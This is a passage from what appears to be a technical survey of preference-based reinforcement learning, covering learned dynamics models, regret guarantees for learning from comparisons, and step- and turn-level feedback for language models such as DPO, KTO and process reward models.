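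Errors are harder to correct without access to the environment. Suppose the recordings show agents going from Right to Dead end but never from Right to Goal, and that a third move from Right, which no agent tried, leads nowhere useful. A neural network still assigns this third move a value, and if that value is 8, the policy will choose the move. An agent that could act would try the move and correct the value, but an offline agent keeps the mistake. The relation for Q used above also carries the error into the estimates for every state that leads to Right.

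Offline methods therefore stay close to the data, as PAWS does by imitating recorded actions. *RENEW* (Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy, 2026) describes three methods that learn a model of the dynamics and avoid relying on it where it may be wrong: MOPO reduces the predicted return where several models disagree, MOReL stops an imagined trajectory when the uncertainty becomes too large, and COMBO lowers the estimated value of unfamiliar actions. The drawback is that the agent may also avoid good actions that are missing from the recordings.

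A fixed dataset also limits the questions, since the evaluator can only compare recorded trajectories. Sim-OPRL, a method from 2025, avoids this limit by learning a dynamics model from the data and asking the evaluator about trajectories that the model generates. The answers train a reward function but don't change the dynamics model.

### Learned dynamics models

Fitting a dynamics model doesn't require an evaluator, because each recorded transition already contains the right answer. The algorithm adjusts a predicted distribution T̂ to maximise

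Σ log T̂(s′ | s, a)

over all the recorded transitions. The agent can then plan or practise inside the model, which saves real experience. It also restores what the early methods assumed, since a learned model can start in any state and try any action.

According to the survey, learning such a model may itself take many samples, especially in continuous systems, and the model's errors often make the policy worse. Errors also accumulate over multiple steps. If a model predicts 88% of single steps correctly and its errors are independent, it gets a ten-step plan entirely right only 28% of the time. A planner can do worse than this if it exploits an error, such as a small mistake about one wall in a maze that makes a blocked route look like a shortcut.

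Metcalf and colleagues make more limited use of the dynamics. Their reward network learns to predict next states, but the agent never plans with those predictions, so it cannot exploit errors in them. The gains described earlier were for PEBBLE. With PrefPPO and 50 comparisons, performance rose from 68% of the true-reward level to between 90% and 120% on four-legged walking and from 51% to 58% on two-legged walking, but fell slightly on the running task.

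### Correcting a dynamics model with preferences

In *RENEW*, the evaluator helps repair the dynamics model instead of the reward by judging which trajectory is more realistic, rather than which is better. For example, suppose one route through a maze takes seven steps along the corridors and another takes three by passing through a wall. An evaluator judging the agent's performance might prefer the shorter route, which would reinforce the model's error. When asked about realism, the evaluator will reject that route and needs no expertise to do so.

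Bhamidipaty and colleagues use the Bradley–Terry model with the log-probability of a segment under the dynamics model as its score:

ℓ(σ) = Σ log T̂(s′ | s, a)

P(σ₁ ≻ σ₂) = 1 / (1 + exp(ℓ(σ₂) − ℓ(σ₁)))

In their experiments, each segment was a single step. Suppose the agent walks into a wall, and the model gives a 60% chance of passing through and a 40% chance of staying put. It therefore predicts a 40% chance that the evaluator will choose staying put, and the loss is 0.92. After training changes the model's probabilities to 5% and 95%, the loss is 0.05. As with DPO, the loss doesn't directly prevent the model from assigning a high probability to a third outcome that nobody has judged.

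Learning dynamics from scratch using preferences is very inefficient. In small puzzle environments, it took about a million preference labels to match or beat the accuracy from 1,000 recorded transitions. A recorded transition contains the complete next state, while a comparison only indicates which of two guesses is closer.

RENEW therefore starts with a model already trained on recorded data and collects feedback where that model is weak. It trains three copies of the model and chooses starting states in proportion to how much the copies disagree. The evaluator compares possible next states that the model generates. RENEW then trains on the answers and measures the disagreement again before the next round.

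With 1,600 labels, the share of maze transitions that the model predicted correctly changed as follows:

| Maze size | Before | Random questions | RENEW |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 5 | 83.8% | 89.7% | 96.5% |
| 10 × 10 | 87.6% | 93.2% | 97.2% |
| 15 × 15 | 87.8% | 92.3% | 94.4% |
| 20 × 20 | 87.9% | 93.2% | 94.9% |

By the earlier calculation, an accuracy of 97.2% would raise the chance of a correct ten-step plan to 75%. However, a single 10 × 10 maze has at most 400 combinations of position and move, so 1,600 labels are enough for at least four per combination. Where somebody can safely collect ordinary recordings, using them to correct such a model would take much less effort.

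Choosing questions selectively also helped preserve what the model had already learned. On the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, 100,000 labels from random starting states made the pretrained model slightly worse, while the same number from RENEW reduced its error by about a third. Bhamidipaty and colleagues suggest that training on random questions overwrites correct predictions with updates from inaccurate imagined steps.

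The benefits were less consistent in continuous spaces. On mountain car and acrobot, random questions beat RENEW when each question offered two candidates. Two candidates drawn from the same continuous distribution tend to be close together, so comparing them gives little information, whereas in a maze they often land on different squares. With eight candidates per question, and therefore fewer training updates for the same number of labels, RENEW did better on both tasks.

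The simulated evaluator knew the true next state and always preferred the closer guess. People may easily spot a robot walking through a wall but miss a joint angle that is wrong by two degrees. The experiments also measured the models' accuracy without training a policy in them, so they don't show how much better an agent would behave.

### Carrying preferences over to new dynamics

A reward function can remain useful when the dynamics change, but most methods still collect new comparisons for every task. In *PrefO2O*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) reuse comparisons from related tasks, including tasks with a different robot. They collected 100 human comparisons for each source task and none for the new one.

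Robots have different numbers of joints and motors, so their states and actions differ in size. PrefO2O first trains a small network for each task to convert that task's data into a common format. Shared networks then encode each segment as a vector and score it. For every comparison, the method subtracts one segment's vector from the other's and compresses the difference. The result is meant to capture contrasts that apply across tasks, such as a direct approach versus a wandering one.

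On the new task, PEBBLE trains the agent, and PrefO2O supplies the labels in place of a person. PrefO2O uses optimal transport to match each new pair of segments with source pairs that play a similar role, then takes a weighted vote of their labels. If source pairs with 60% of the matching weight favour the first segment, those with 30% favour the second and those with 10% are ties, the new label favours the first segment with a confidence of 0.6. The method then multiplies this confidence by a factor that shrinks as the new pair becomes less like the source data. For a pair that the method reconstructs as accurately as the average source pair, the factor is 0.37, so the label has a weight of 0.22 in the Bradley–Terry loss.

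Wang and colleagues report that, in simulation, PrefO2O matched or exceeded a method trained on the new task with labels from the true reward. That method learned its reward model from scratch, while PrefO2O started from a pretrained one, so the comparison doesn't show that borrowed labels are better than correct ones. Moving between different robots reduced performance by 5 to 15 percentage points.

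Policies trained in simulation were also tested on a real arm. Those trained with PrefO2O succeeded in 7 of 10 attempts at stacking cubes and 6 of 10 at picking up and placing an object. Those trained with PEARL, an earlier method that matches raw states and actions, succeeded in 2 of 10 and 1 of 10, respectively. Twenty attempts per method suggest a real difference but are too few to measure it precisely.

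PrefO2O reduces the number of labels needed on the new task, but the agent still needs a simulator and full training on that task. The source tasks must also involve the qualities that matter in the new one. If no source task includes comparisons of gentle and rough handling, a robot can't learn from the source labels to be careful with an egg.

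## What can be proved when the dynamics are unknown

Many of the methods described so far learn from comparisons without a transition model, but experiments show only that they work on the tasks tested. A proof applies to every environment that meets its assumptions. Researchers began publishing such proofs for preference-based learning in 2019, mostly for environments with a finite number of states and actions.

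### What a guarantee bounds

Some guarantees limit cumulative regret, the total value that an algorithm loses while it is learning. In each round, the agent usually runs two policies, π₁ and π₂, and the evaluator compares the resulting trajectories. If V(π) is the expected return of a policy and π* is the best policy, the regret over T rounds is

regret = Σ ( V(π*) − ½ (V(π₁) + V(π₂)) )

In the small environment from the first section, comparing a policy that goes to Left with one that goes to Goal adds 5 − ½(2 + 5) = 1.5 to the regret. Comparing the best policy with itself adds no regret, but if both trajectories are the same, the answer gives no information about the rewards. The algorithm therefore has to incur some regret to learn.

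An agent that never improves loses the same amount in every round, so its regret grows in proportion to T. Most of the bounds below grow with √T, and one grows with T^(2/3). With a constant of 10, the two rates look like this:

| Rounds | 10√T | Average per round | 10T^(2/3) | Average per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 1 | 215 | 2.15 |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 0.1 | 4,642 | 0.46 |
| 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 0.01 | 100,000 | 0.1 |

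Other guarantees bound the number of comparisons needed to find, with high probability, a policy whose expected return is within ε of the best. Losses during learning don't count, which suits training in a simulator. Cumulative regret matters more in a clinical trial, where each trajectory may be a patient's treatment.

### Sampling possible environments

*Dueling Posterior Sampling for Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Novoseller, Wei and colleagues, 2019) gave the first regret guarantee. Its algorithm keeps one probability distribution over the dynamics and another over the rewards of single steps. In each round, it draws two complete environments from these distributions, computes the best policy for each, runs both policies and asks the evaluator to compare the trajectories. It then updates both distributions.

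The random draws make the agent explore. If moving right from Start has succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts, the drawn probability of success will usually be between 0.3 and 0.8, so the two policies may well differ. After 600 successes in 1,000 attempts, the drawn probability will usually be between 0.57 and 0.63.

With S states, A actions and T single time steps, the regret approaches a rate of

S √(2 A T log A)

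This result is an average over environments drawn from the starting distribution, and it holds only asymptotically, after an unspecified amount of learning. The central step of the proof would hold from the first round if the dynamics were known, but it holds only in the limit when they are learned. The proof also replaces the Bradley–Terry model with the assumption that the probability of preferring one trajectory to another increases linearly with the difference in their returns.

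Novoseller and colleagues tested the algorithm with simulated evaluators on mountain car, random environments with ten states, and RiverSwim, a six-state task in which a small, easily found reward distracts the agent from a larger one. The algorithm clearly beat every-visit preference Monte Carlo and did nearly as well as a similar algorithm that was given the true rewards. Versions that modelled the rewards with Gaussian processes often did best, although the regret proof doesn't cover them.

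### A finite number of comparisons

In *Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Finite-Time Guarantees*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2020) point out that the time before the asymptotic rate applies could grow exponentially with episode length. They prove the first bounds that hold after a stated number of steps and comparisons.

Xu and colleagues assume that the better policy's chance of winning a comparison exceeds 50% by at least a fixed multiple of its lead in expected return. Without this assumption, the better policy can lose most comparisons. Suppose one policy earns 1 with a probability of 10% and otherwise nothing, while another always earns 0.01. The first has ten times the expected return but loses 90% of comparisons if the evaluator never makes mistakes. Preferences can even form a cycle, in which policy A usually beats B, B usually beats C, and C usually beats A.

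One algorithm requires a simulator that can start in any state. It works backwards from the last step, and in each state it compares roll-outs that begin with different actions and then follow the policy already learned for the later steps. With returns between 0 and 1 and H steps per episode, this takes on the order of H²SA/ε² comparisons, ignoring logarithms. For 10 steps, 100 states, 4 actions and ε = 0.1, the formula gives 4 million. The known lower bound, SA/ε², gives 40,000, so a much better algorithm might exist.

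Without such a simulator, the agent has to reach each state itself. The algorithm assigns a reward of 1 for arriving in the chosen state, and the agent learns to get there by ordinary reinforcement learning. The agent tries the first action on one arrival and the second on the next, and the evaluator compares what followed. Reaching the state this way takes more steps in the environment than the resets in preference-based approximate policy iteration, but no additional human judgements. The algorithm may leave the action undecided in states that the agent can hardly ever reach, but those states contribute little to any policy's expected return.

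### Dueling RL

*Dueling RL* (Pacchiano, Saha and Lee, 2021) bounds cumulative regret at every finite T under the Bradley–Terry model. It scores a trajectory by a weighted sum of d known features of the whole trajectory. These features can depend on the order of events, so the score doesn't have to be a sum over steps, and the best policy may need memory.

They first assume that the transition probabilities are known, so the algorithm can calculate any policy's average features without running it. In each round, it fits the weights to the answers so far and keeps every policy that could still be the best, given the uncertainty in the weights. It then runs the two of these policies whose average features differ most in directions where it has little data. In the small environment, the algorithm would eventually rule out going to Dead end, then compare Left with Goal until it could rule out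 Left. After that, it would compare going to Goal with itself.

With probability at least 1 − δ, the regret is at most

(4κb + 2a) √(2Td log(1 + TB/(κd)))

The symbols have these meanings:

- T is the number of rounds and d is the number of features.
- B limits the length of a trajectory's feature vector, and W limits the length of the weight vector.
- κ is 1 divided by the smallest slope of the logistic function over the range of possible scores. It is about 5 if scores lie between −1 and 1, but about 150 for a range of −5 to 5.
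- a and b measure the uncertainty in the estimates. Both grow with √d, increase slowly with T, and are larger for a smaller δ. The first is also proportional to B times W.

The upper bound therefore grows roughly as d√T, which nearly matches the lower bound for related problems. It doesn't explicitly depend on the number of states or actions.

The constants are large, however. With three features, B = W = 1 and δ = 5%, the bound after 10,000 rounds is about 300,000, although an agent can't lose more than 2 per round, or 20,000 in total. The bound falls below 2 per round only after more than seven million rounds. Actual regret may be far lower, so the result is more useful for showing how regret grows than for predicting its size.

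If the transitions are unknown, the algorithm estimates them from observed frequencies and gives each state-action pair a bonus for uncertainty. The bonus shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of visits, so after 400 visits it is about a tenth of what it was after 4. The algorithm adds up the bonuses along each policy's predicted trajectories and uses the total to decide which policies could still be best and which to try. Regret still grows with √T, but the bound also increases with the numbers of states and actions, because the algorithm has to learn where each action leads.

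A high average return may not be enough if accidents are serious. Zhao, Aguilar Escamill and colleagues (2024), in *RA-PbRL*, use similar trajectory scores but can optimise, for example, the average of the worst outcomes. Suppose going left earns 2, while going right earns 5 with probability 0.6 and otherwise nothing. Going right has the higher average, 3, but the worst 40% of its outcomes average 0, so an agent concerned with those outcomes should go left. Zhao and colleagues prove that regret on such objectives also grows more slowly than the number of episodes.

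### Optimism about rewards and dynamics

Many proofs of this kind rely on optimism. The algorithm considers every combination of rewards and dynamics that fits the data reasonably well, chooses the one with the highest achievable return, and follows the best policy for it. If the true environment is among the combinations, the predicted return Ṽ is at least as high as the true optimum V(π*). The loss in that round is therefore

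V(π*) − V(π) ≤ Ṽ − V(π)

The right-hand side is the prediction error for the policy the agent runs. If the prediction was accurate, the agent loses little. If the prediction was too high, the agent visits the states where the error lies, and the new data help to correct it.

Suppose that, after some experience, the chance of reaching Goal by going right could be anywhere from 0.5 to 0.7, and Goal's reward could be anywhere from 4.5 to 5.5. The optimistic return is 0.7 × 5.5 = 3.85, so the agent goes right instead of taking the 2 from Left. If the true values are 0.6 and 5, the return is 3, and the error of 0.85 comes partly from the dynamics and partly from the reward. When such errors shrink like c/√n after n rounds, their sum is

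c (1 + 1/√2 + 1/√3 + … + 1/√T) ≤ 2c√T

This is why the regret bounds contain a square root. The hard part of a proof is showing that the errors shrink this quickly.

Comparisons leave a constant in the scores undetermined, and a large constant would make any model look optimistic. The algorithm in *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (2025) therefore maximises the difference between a policy's predicted score and that of a fixed reference policy, so the constant cancels. It subtracts a penalty if the rewards disagree with the comparisons, and another if the predicted values are inconsistent with the observed transitions.

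The same reasoning can extend beyond tables of states. *Human-in-the-loop* (2022) allows general families of functions for both the dynamics and the preferences. Its algorithm fits both by least squares, measures the uncertainty in each and keeps the policies that are probably close to the best. The agent then runs the pair of these policies that explores the most. When the dynamics and preferences both have a linear structure, the paper also proves a lower bound on regret, which shows how far its regret bound could be improved.

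### Turning comparisons back into rewards

Wang, Liu and Jin (2023), in *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?*, reuse an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm by placing an interface between it and the evaluator. The interface keeps one fixed reference trajectory and a set of reward functions that fit the evaluator's answers so far. When the algorithm needs a reward for a new trajectory, the interface checks whether these functions roughly agree on the difference in reward between that trajectory and the reference. If they do, it returns the difference as the reward. Otherwise, the evaluator compares the two trajectories many times, and the interface calculates the difference from the share of comparisons the new trajectory wins, for example by inverting the Bradley–Terry formula.

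They prove that the agent needs no more experience in the environment than it would with true rewards, provided the ordinary algorithm tolerates small reward errors. The number of comparisons is at most on the order of

D² / (m² g²)

ignoring logarithms, where m is the smallest slope of the curve that turns score differences into probabilities, and g is the reward error that the ordinary algorithm tolerates. D is the eluder dimension, which measures how many times an algorithm can be badly wrong about new cases before it has identified the right function. For weighted sums, it is roughly the number of features. The number of comparisons depends on how hard the reward is to learn, and does not grow with the agent's total experience.

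With D = 3, rewards accurate to 0.1 and scores between −1 and 1, this approach's formula requires about 32,000 repeated answers to a single question, ignoring constant factors. The answers must also be independent, so asking one person repeatedly would not work.

The slope matters because nearly certain answers provide little information about the size of a difference. With a thousand answers, the standard error of the estimated lead is about 0.06 when the true lead is 0, but about 0.39 when it is 5. Wang and colleagues also prove that if the curve is unknown, the best policy can be impossible to identify even when there are only two candidate curves.

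### Coverage and pessimism with fixed data

An algorithm with a fixed dataset can't test an optimistic guess. It needs data that cover the behaviour of a good policy, and it has to be pessimistic about everything else. The usual measure of coverage is

C = the largest value of (probability under the best policy) / (probability in the data)

over all steps, states and actions. Suppose the recorded agents went right from Start 10% of the time and then on to Goal half the time. The best policy always does both, so the ratios are 1/0.1 = 10 and 1/0.05 = 20, and C is 20. If no recorded agent ever went to Goal, C would be infinite and there would be no guarantee.

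*When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (Ren and Xie, 2026) combines this measure with a pessimistic algorithm. For its current policy, the algorithm searches for rewards and values that fit the data but make the policy look as bad as possible relative to the recorded behaviour. It then shifts the policy towards actions whose estimated values are still high. Actions with little data can receive very low estimates, so the data need to cover the best policy but not every alternative.

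In the first setting, each trajectory is labelled with a noisy measurement of its total reward. If each step's reward lies between 0 and 1, about H⁴C/ε² trajectories of H steps are enough to get within ε of the best return. With H = 10, C = 20 and ε = 1, this is 200,000 trajectories, ignoring constants and logarithms.

Ren and Xie also prove that no algorithm can avoid the factor H⁴. The known lower bound with a reward label at every step grows only as H³. Their hard example has one state per step, two actions and deterministic outcomes, so the extra factor of H comes entirely from having one label for the whole trajectory.

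Their bound for comparisons has the same dependence on H and C, multiplied by a constant that depends on the preference model. This result assumes that the return is a sum of step rewards. If a trajectory succeeds only when every step succeeds, learning from a success-or-failure label can require exponentially many trajectories. Getting the expected shortfall in success probability below 1/8 can take at least 262,144 trajectories for 20 steps and at least about 268 million for 30 steps. This holds even when outcomes are certain and C is at most 2. The data can contain many examples of each correct action but hardly any trajectories that combine them all, and a failure doesn't show which step went wrong.

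### Changing preferences and a single final policy

The bound that grows with T^(2/3) comes from the work of Tsuchiya and colleagues on state-by-state comparisons. They let the preferences change arbitrarily between episodes and measure regret against the best fixed policy in hindsight. With K options and known transitions, regret grows as

(H³SK)^(1/3) T^(2/3)

apart from logarithms, and they prove that no algorithm can do better in general. To learn an option's Borda score, the agent has to try random pairs, including bad ones. In the environment they use for the lower bound, the informative pairs also send the agent to worse states for the rest of the episode.

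Unknown transitions add terms to the bound that grow more slowly with T, but one of them is HS⁴K². With 10 steps, 100 states and 5 options, that term is 25 billion. An agent can lose at most 10 per episode, so the bound is uninformative for at least the first 2.5 billion episodes.

*Best Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Feedback* (Agnihotri, Jain and colleagues, 2026) measures only simple regret, the shortfall of the policy chosen at the end. Its algorithm starts with a fixed set of comparisons and then collects new ones by drawing two possible environments per episode, much like dueling posterior sampling. After N new episodes, the bound on simple regret is on the order of √(S²AH³/N), so quadrupling the number of episodes halves it.

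In the experiments, more initial comparisons and a more reliable evaluator each reduced regret substantially. The algorithm had lower regret than Dueling RL and dueling posterior sampling on RiverSwim and mountain car. Dueling RL didn't use the initial comparisons, though, so part of its disadvantage comes from having less data.

### Which algorithms can be run

Dueling posterior sampling is easy to run when there are few states, because each round only requires solving two small environments. Xu and colleagues report that their algorithm is simple to implement and beats earlier methods in simulation. Tsuchiya and colleagues present two algorithms and test both on small problems. One solves an optimisation problem over all states in every episode. The other updates each state with a simple formula and runs faster, but its regret bound is larger by a factor of H^(1/3)K^(2/3).

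The reduction by Wang and colleagues can use any sufficiently robust reinforcement learning algorithm, but it must also check whether the remaining reward functions agree. This check is manageable for a weighted sum of a few features but much harder for a neural network. The pessimistic algorithm by Ren and Xie is similarly difficult to run because it searches over rewards and values together in every iteration. Ren and Xie's main results are purely theoretical.

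Dueling RL and the algorithm in *Human-in-the-loop* are mainly theoretical constructions. Wang and colleagues describe the *Human-in-the-loop* algorithm as computationally inefficient even for finite tables of states. Dueling RL must search policies that can depend on the entire history. If each of two actions can lead to two states, ten steps produce about 350,000 possible histories, and there are about 2^350,000 ways to choose an action for each. Agnihotri and colleagues call Dueling RL computationally infeasible, though they ran it as a baseline on their two small tasks.

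Their own algorithm also needs an approximation, because the exact distribution over rewards is hard to calculate under the Bradley–Terry model. The practical version randomly keeps each initial comparison with 60% probability and each new one with 75%, and adds random noise to its starting assumptions. It then treats the best fit as a random draw from the distribution. This made the method usable for image generation with a dataset of more than 500,000 human preferences, where it achieved higher final rewards than dueling posterior sampling. However, the regret bound assumes exact draws, so it doesn't cover this approximation.

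## Feedback on steps and turns in language models

When a language model writes text, the training algorithm can compute the result of every action in advance and restart from any point, as many early preference-based methods required. This is no longer true when the model searches the web, runs code or talks with somebody.

### Text generation as a decision process

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, describe writing as a decision process with these parts:

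- The state is the prompt and all the tokens written so far.
- The action is the next token.
- The next state is the old text with the new token at the end.
- The episode ends with a special token that closes the answer.

In text generation, the set of actions is finite, the dynamics are known, and an algorithm can copy any unfinished text and continue it any number of times. The states are also discrete, but there are far too many to store in a table of values. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a text has 10⁵⁰ possible continuations of ten tokens. Even trying every action once in a single state would take 100,000 roll-outs.

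*CPGD* (2025) contrasts this token-level process with a response-level one, in which the whole answer is a single action and the prompt is the only state. Standard training mixes the two. As Rafailov and colleagues point out, it fits a reward to whole answers and assigns that reward at the last token, but updates the policy token by token.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) also treats the answer as one action. However, the log-probability of an answer is a sum over its tokens, so its score is too. For the best policy, the contribution of one token is

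β log( π*(a | s) / π₀(a | s) ) = r(s, a) + V*(s′) − V*(s)

where V* is the best achievable value from a state, including the penalty for departing from the reference policy π₀. When the terms are added up, the values cancel except for that of the prompt, which both answers share. Comparisons of whole answers therefore produce a score for every token, and the added V* terms leave the best policy unchanged, as in reward shaping. The comparisons still constrain only the totals, so individual token scores can be wrong.

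### Tools, people and the choice of unit

When a language model uses a tool, the text includes output that the model didn't write. *Reinforcing Multi-Turn Reasoning in LLM Agents* (Wei, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) therefore treats each turn as a step of the process. The state is the interaction so far, the model's action is to write one turn, and the environment's reply involves chance. Part of the state can also be hidden from the model. *Rewarding the Scientific Process* (Qiu, Du and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that analyse data and includes the files and the code interpreter in the state, but the agent sees only what the interpreter returns.

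Restarting is still possible if a program can save and restore the tool's state. But restarting can't undo an email the agent has sent or make a person forget a question.

The evaluator can judge units of different sizes:

| Unit | Example of a judgement | What the algorithm still has to work out |
|---|---|---|
| Whole answer | This proof is better than that one | Which parts made it better |
| Turn | This search was useful | Which words in the turn mattered |
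| Reasoning step | This line of algebra is wrong | How much the mistake affects the result |
| Token | This word is better here than that one | What the choice leads to, if the judgement was only local |

People rarely judge single tokens, but an algorithm can still assign rewards to them. *Token-level Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) does this and uses the regret model of preferences to derive a loss for the policy.

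### Approving an answer without comparing it

DPO needs two answers to the same prompt, but a chatbot's user usually sees one answer and may rate it with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. In *KTO*, Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024) developed a loss for such labels and named it after Kahneman and Tversky, whose prospect theory holds that people judge outcomes as gains or losses relative to a reference point.

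An answer's score is r = log( π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) ), which measures how much more probable training has made it. The reference point z₀ is the KL divergence of the policy from π₀, or the average score of the policy's own answers. The loss for one answer is

- λ₊ (1 − σ(β(r − z₀))) if the evaluator approved of it
- λ₋ (1 − σ(β(z₀ − r))) if the evaluator disapproved of it

where σ is the logistic function and λ₊ and λ₋ are weights. In the earlier DPO example, training raised the preferred answer from 10% to 20% and lowered the rejected one from 20% to 10%. If all other answers keep their probabilities, z₀ is 0.07. With β = 0.5 and both weights at 1, the loss falls from 0.50 to 0.42 for the first answer and from 0.50 to 0.41 for the second. Each label counts separately, so the two answers could have come from different prompts.

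If training makes an approved answer more probable in a crude way that also moves the policy far from π₀, z₀ rises and cancels the gain. Calculating z₀ exactly would be slow, so the algorithm estimates it by pairing prompts with answers to other prompts in the same batch.

Ethayarajh and colleagues tested models with 1 to 30 billion parameters. KTO, trained on pairs split into two separate labels, worked at least as well as DPO on the original pairs. In one test, GPT-4 compared the answers of a fine-tuned Mistral-7B model with reference answers. The model won 60.0% of the comparisons after DPO, 65.2% after KTO, and 63.1% after KTO with only one answer per prompt, which reduced the data by 72%. The margins of error were about 3.6 percentage points, so KTO's advantage over DPO with less data could be due to chance. With Llama-7B, KTO could still outperform DPO after the researchers discarded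 90% of the approved answers and gave the rest about 13 times as much weight.

KTO caps the loss for each label, so labels that strongly contradict the current policy have little effect on training. This protects the model from mistaken labels, but the model may also fail to learn from good answers that it gives very low probability.

### Process reward models

A correct final answer can follow from faulty reasoning, and one slip can spoil a solution that is otherwise right. A process reward model therefore scores each step, while an outcome reward model scores only the complete solution. In 2022, Uesato and colleagues found that the two kinds of feedback led to similar accuracy on grade-school mathematics. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, repeated the comparison with harder problems, a stronger model and far more labels. Their procedure was:

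1. A language model writes solutions with one step per line.
2. People label each step as positive, negative or neutral, up to the first mistake.
3. The reward model learns to predict, after each step, whether that step is correct.
4. The score of a solution is the product of these probabilities, which estimates the chance that every step is correct.
5. For a new problem, the reward model picks the highest-scoring of many solutions.

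Stopping the step labels at the first mistake keeps the comparison fair, because both kinds of feedback then show that a wrong solution contains an error, and the step labels add only its location.

The researchers collected 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions. They preferred to show people solutions that the current reward model rated highly but that ended in a wrong answer, since the reward model must have misjudged at least one step. In a smaller simulation, selecting solutions this way made labels about 2.6 times as efficient.

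On 234 questions from new science and mathematics exams, using the process model to choose among 100 solutions per question gave the correct answer 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for the outcome model and 61.3% for a majority vote. The two reward models were trained on different data, but step labels also gave better results in smaller experiments that used the same solutions for both types of feedback, with the large process model labelling the solutions in place of people. Lightman and colleagues did not use either reward model to train the model that wrote the solutions.

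### Estimating step labels from completions

Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, replaced the human labels with roll-outs. After each step of a solution, a language model completes the text eight times, and a program checks the final answers. A soft label is the fraction of correct completions. A hard label is 1 if at least one completion is correct and 0 otherwise. Suppose the results for two consecutive steps are:

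| | Correct completions | Soft label | Hard label |
|---|---|---|---|
| After step 1 | 6 of 8 | 0.75 | 1 |
| After step 2 | 2 of 8 | 0.25 | 1 |

The hard labels do not show the drop. The soft labels estimate the value of each unfinished text for the model that completes it, so their difference, −0.5, estimates the advantage of step 2. Eight completions give only a rough estimate, with a standard error of about 0.15 for each soft label and 0.22 for the difference. Hard labels can also overrate a step, because a step that leaves a 5% chance of success still has a 34% chance of at least one correct completion in eight.

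For reinforcement learning, Wang, Li and colleagues used the hard labels because they were easier to train on. Rewards after each step raised the accuracy of Mistral-7B from 77.9% to 84.1% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and from 28.6% to 33.0% on the harder MATH problems. An outcome reward model raised it to 81.8% on GSM8K and 31.3% on MATH. Current models are much stronger, but the labelling method is still used.

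A fall from 0.75 to 0.25 doesn't prove that step 2 is wrong, since it may be the correct start of a laborious method. Conversely, a model may notice a wrong step and repair it. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, argue that completions measure future prospects, while a process reward model should judge whether the current step is correct. They trained the same kind of model on labels from different sources:

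| Source of labels | Training examples | Finding the first mistake (F1) | Correct answers when choosing from 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completions | 860,000 | 40.1 | 65.9% |
| AI judge | 860,000 | 46.5 | 65.3% |
| People | 264,000 | 56.5 | 64.9% |

The F1 score combines accuracy on solutions with a mistake and on solutions without one. Human labels were clearly best for finding mistakes, even with less than a third of the data. The ranking reversed for choosing final answers, but the differences were small. A majority vote did better than all three, at 66.2%. Choosing answers favours a reward model that accepts faulty reasoning when the result is right, so it is a poor test of whether the model can check steps.

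### Pairs with a shared beginning

An algorithm can also use completions to compare steps. Suppose it tries two versions of step 2 after the same step 1, and 2 of 8 completions are correct with the first version and 7 of 8 with the second. If the two versions were equally good, a difference this large would occur only about 4% of the time. The algorithm can store the second version as preferred. This is an action preference, obtained much as in the roll-out comparisons of 2012.

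DPO can learn from the pair directly. Both texts have the same tokens up to the fork, so those tokens contribute equally to both scores and cancel. The update therefore depends only on what the model wrote after the fork.

*Retrieval, Reward, and Training Protocols* (Zhao, Ding and colleagues, 2026) describes two methods for training search agents on trajectories that share a beginning. ReasonRAG collects branching trajectories from a stronger model and turns them into pairs for DPO. Tree-GRPO branches the agent's own searches and compares the results, which also saves tool calls because the branches share their earlier searches.

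Conversations are harder to compare because the user's replies can differ even when the model says the same thing. Suppose one assistant answers a vague request immediately, while another first asks what the user needs. An evaluator who sees only the first turn may prefer the immediate answer, while one who sees both full conversations may prefer the question. But if the second user also happened to explain the problem better, the preference for the question is partly due to luck.

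Rafailov and colleagues suggest multi-turn dialogue as an application of token-level DPO, but their derivation assumes that each action fully determines the next state. When a user's reply is better or worse than expected, the values of successive states no longer cancel exactly. The regret model avoids this problem only by assuming that evaluators judge the assistant's choices and disregard luck in the user's replies.

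### Experiments with step and outcome rewards

Most of the recent comparisons use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). The algorithm samples several answers to the same prompt and gives each the advantage

(its reward − the group's average reward) / the group's standard deviation

If one of four answers is correct and earns a reward of 1 while the others earn 0, its advantage is 1.73 and theirs is −0.58. If all four fail, the group provides no signal. With only an outcome reward, every token in an answer gets the same advantage, including those in the good steps of a failed attempt.

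Palandye, Glick and Kaul (2026), in *Reward Granularity in RLVR*, trained a model with 0.5 billion parameters on GSM8K. The step reward was the share of its calculations that matched a worked solution, with a penalty for writing too many steps. They mixed this reward with one for the final answer:

| Weight on steps | Weight on final answer | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 63.7% |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 61.1% |
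| 0.5 | 0.5 | 57.4% |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 49.3% |
| 0 | 1 | 53.8% |

Step rewards alone gave the highest accuracy but not the best reasoning. On 45 questions, 22% of the solutions from step rewards were logically well formed, compared with 40% for outcome rewards and 60% for the 0.9 mixture. According to the paper's abstract, however, step rewards lead to more valid reasoning. The step rewards also drew on worked solutions, so they contained more information than the final answers did.

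When models use tools, the results depend heavily on the set-up. Wei and colleagues trained a model with 7 billion parameters to search Wikipedia in one turn and answer in the next. Its answers matched the correct ones exactly 50% of the time when each turn had its own reward, 33% when the same rewards were added into one total for the trajectory, and 0% when only the outcome was rewarded. The outcome-only model also scored zero for tool use and did worse than the untrained model. This shows that turn rewards can prevent a collapse, but not how much they add when outcome training works.

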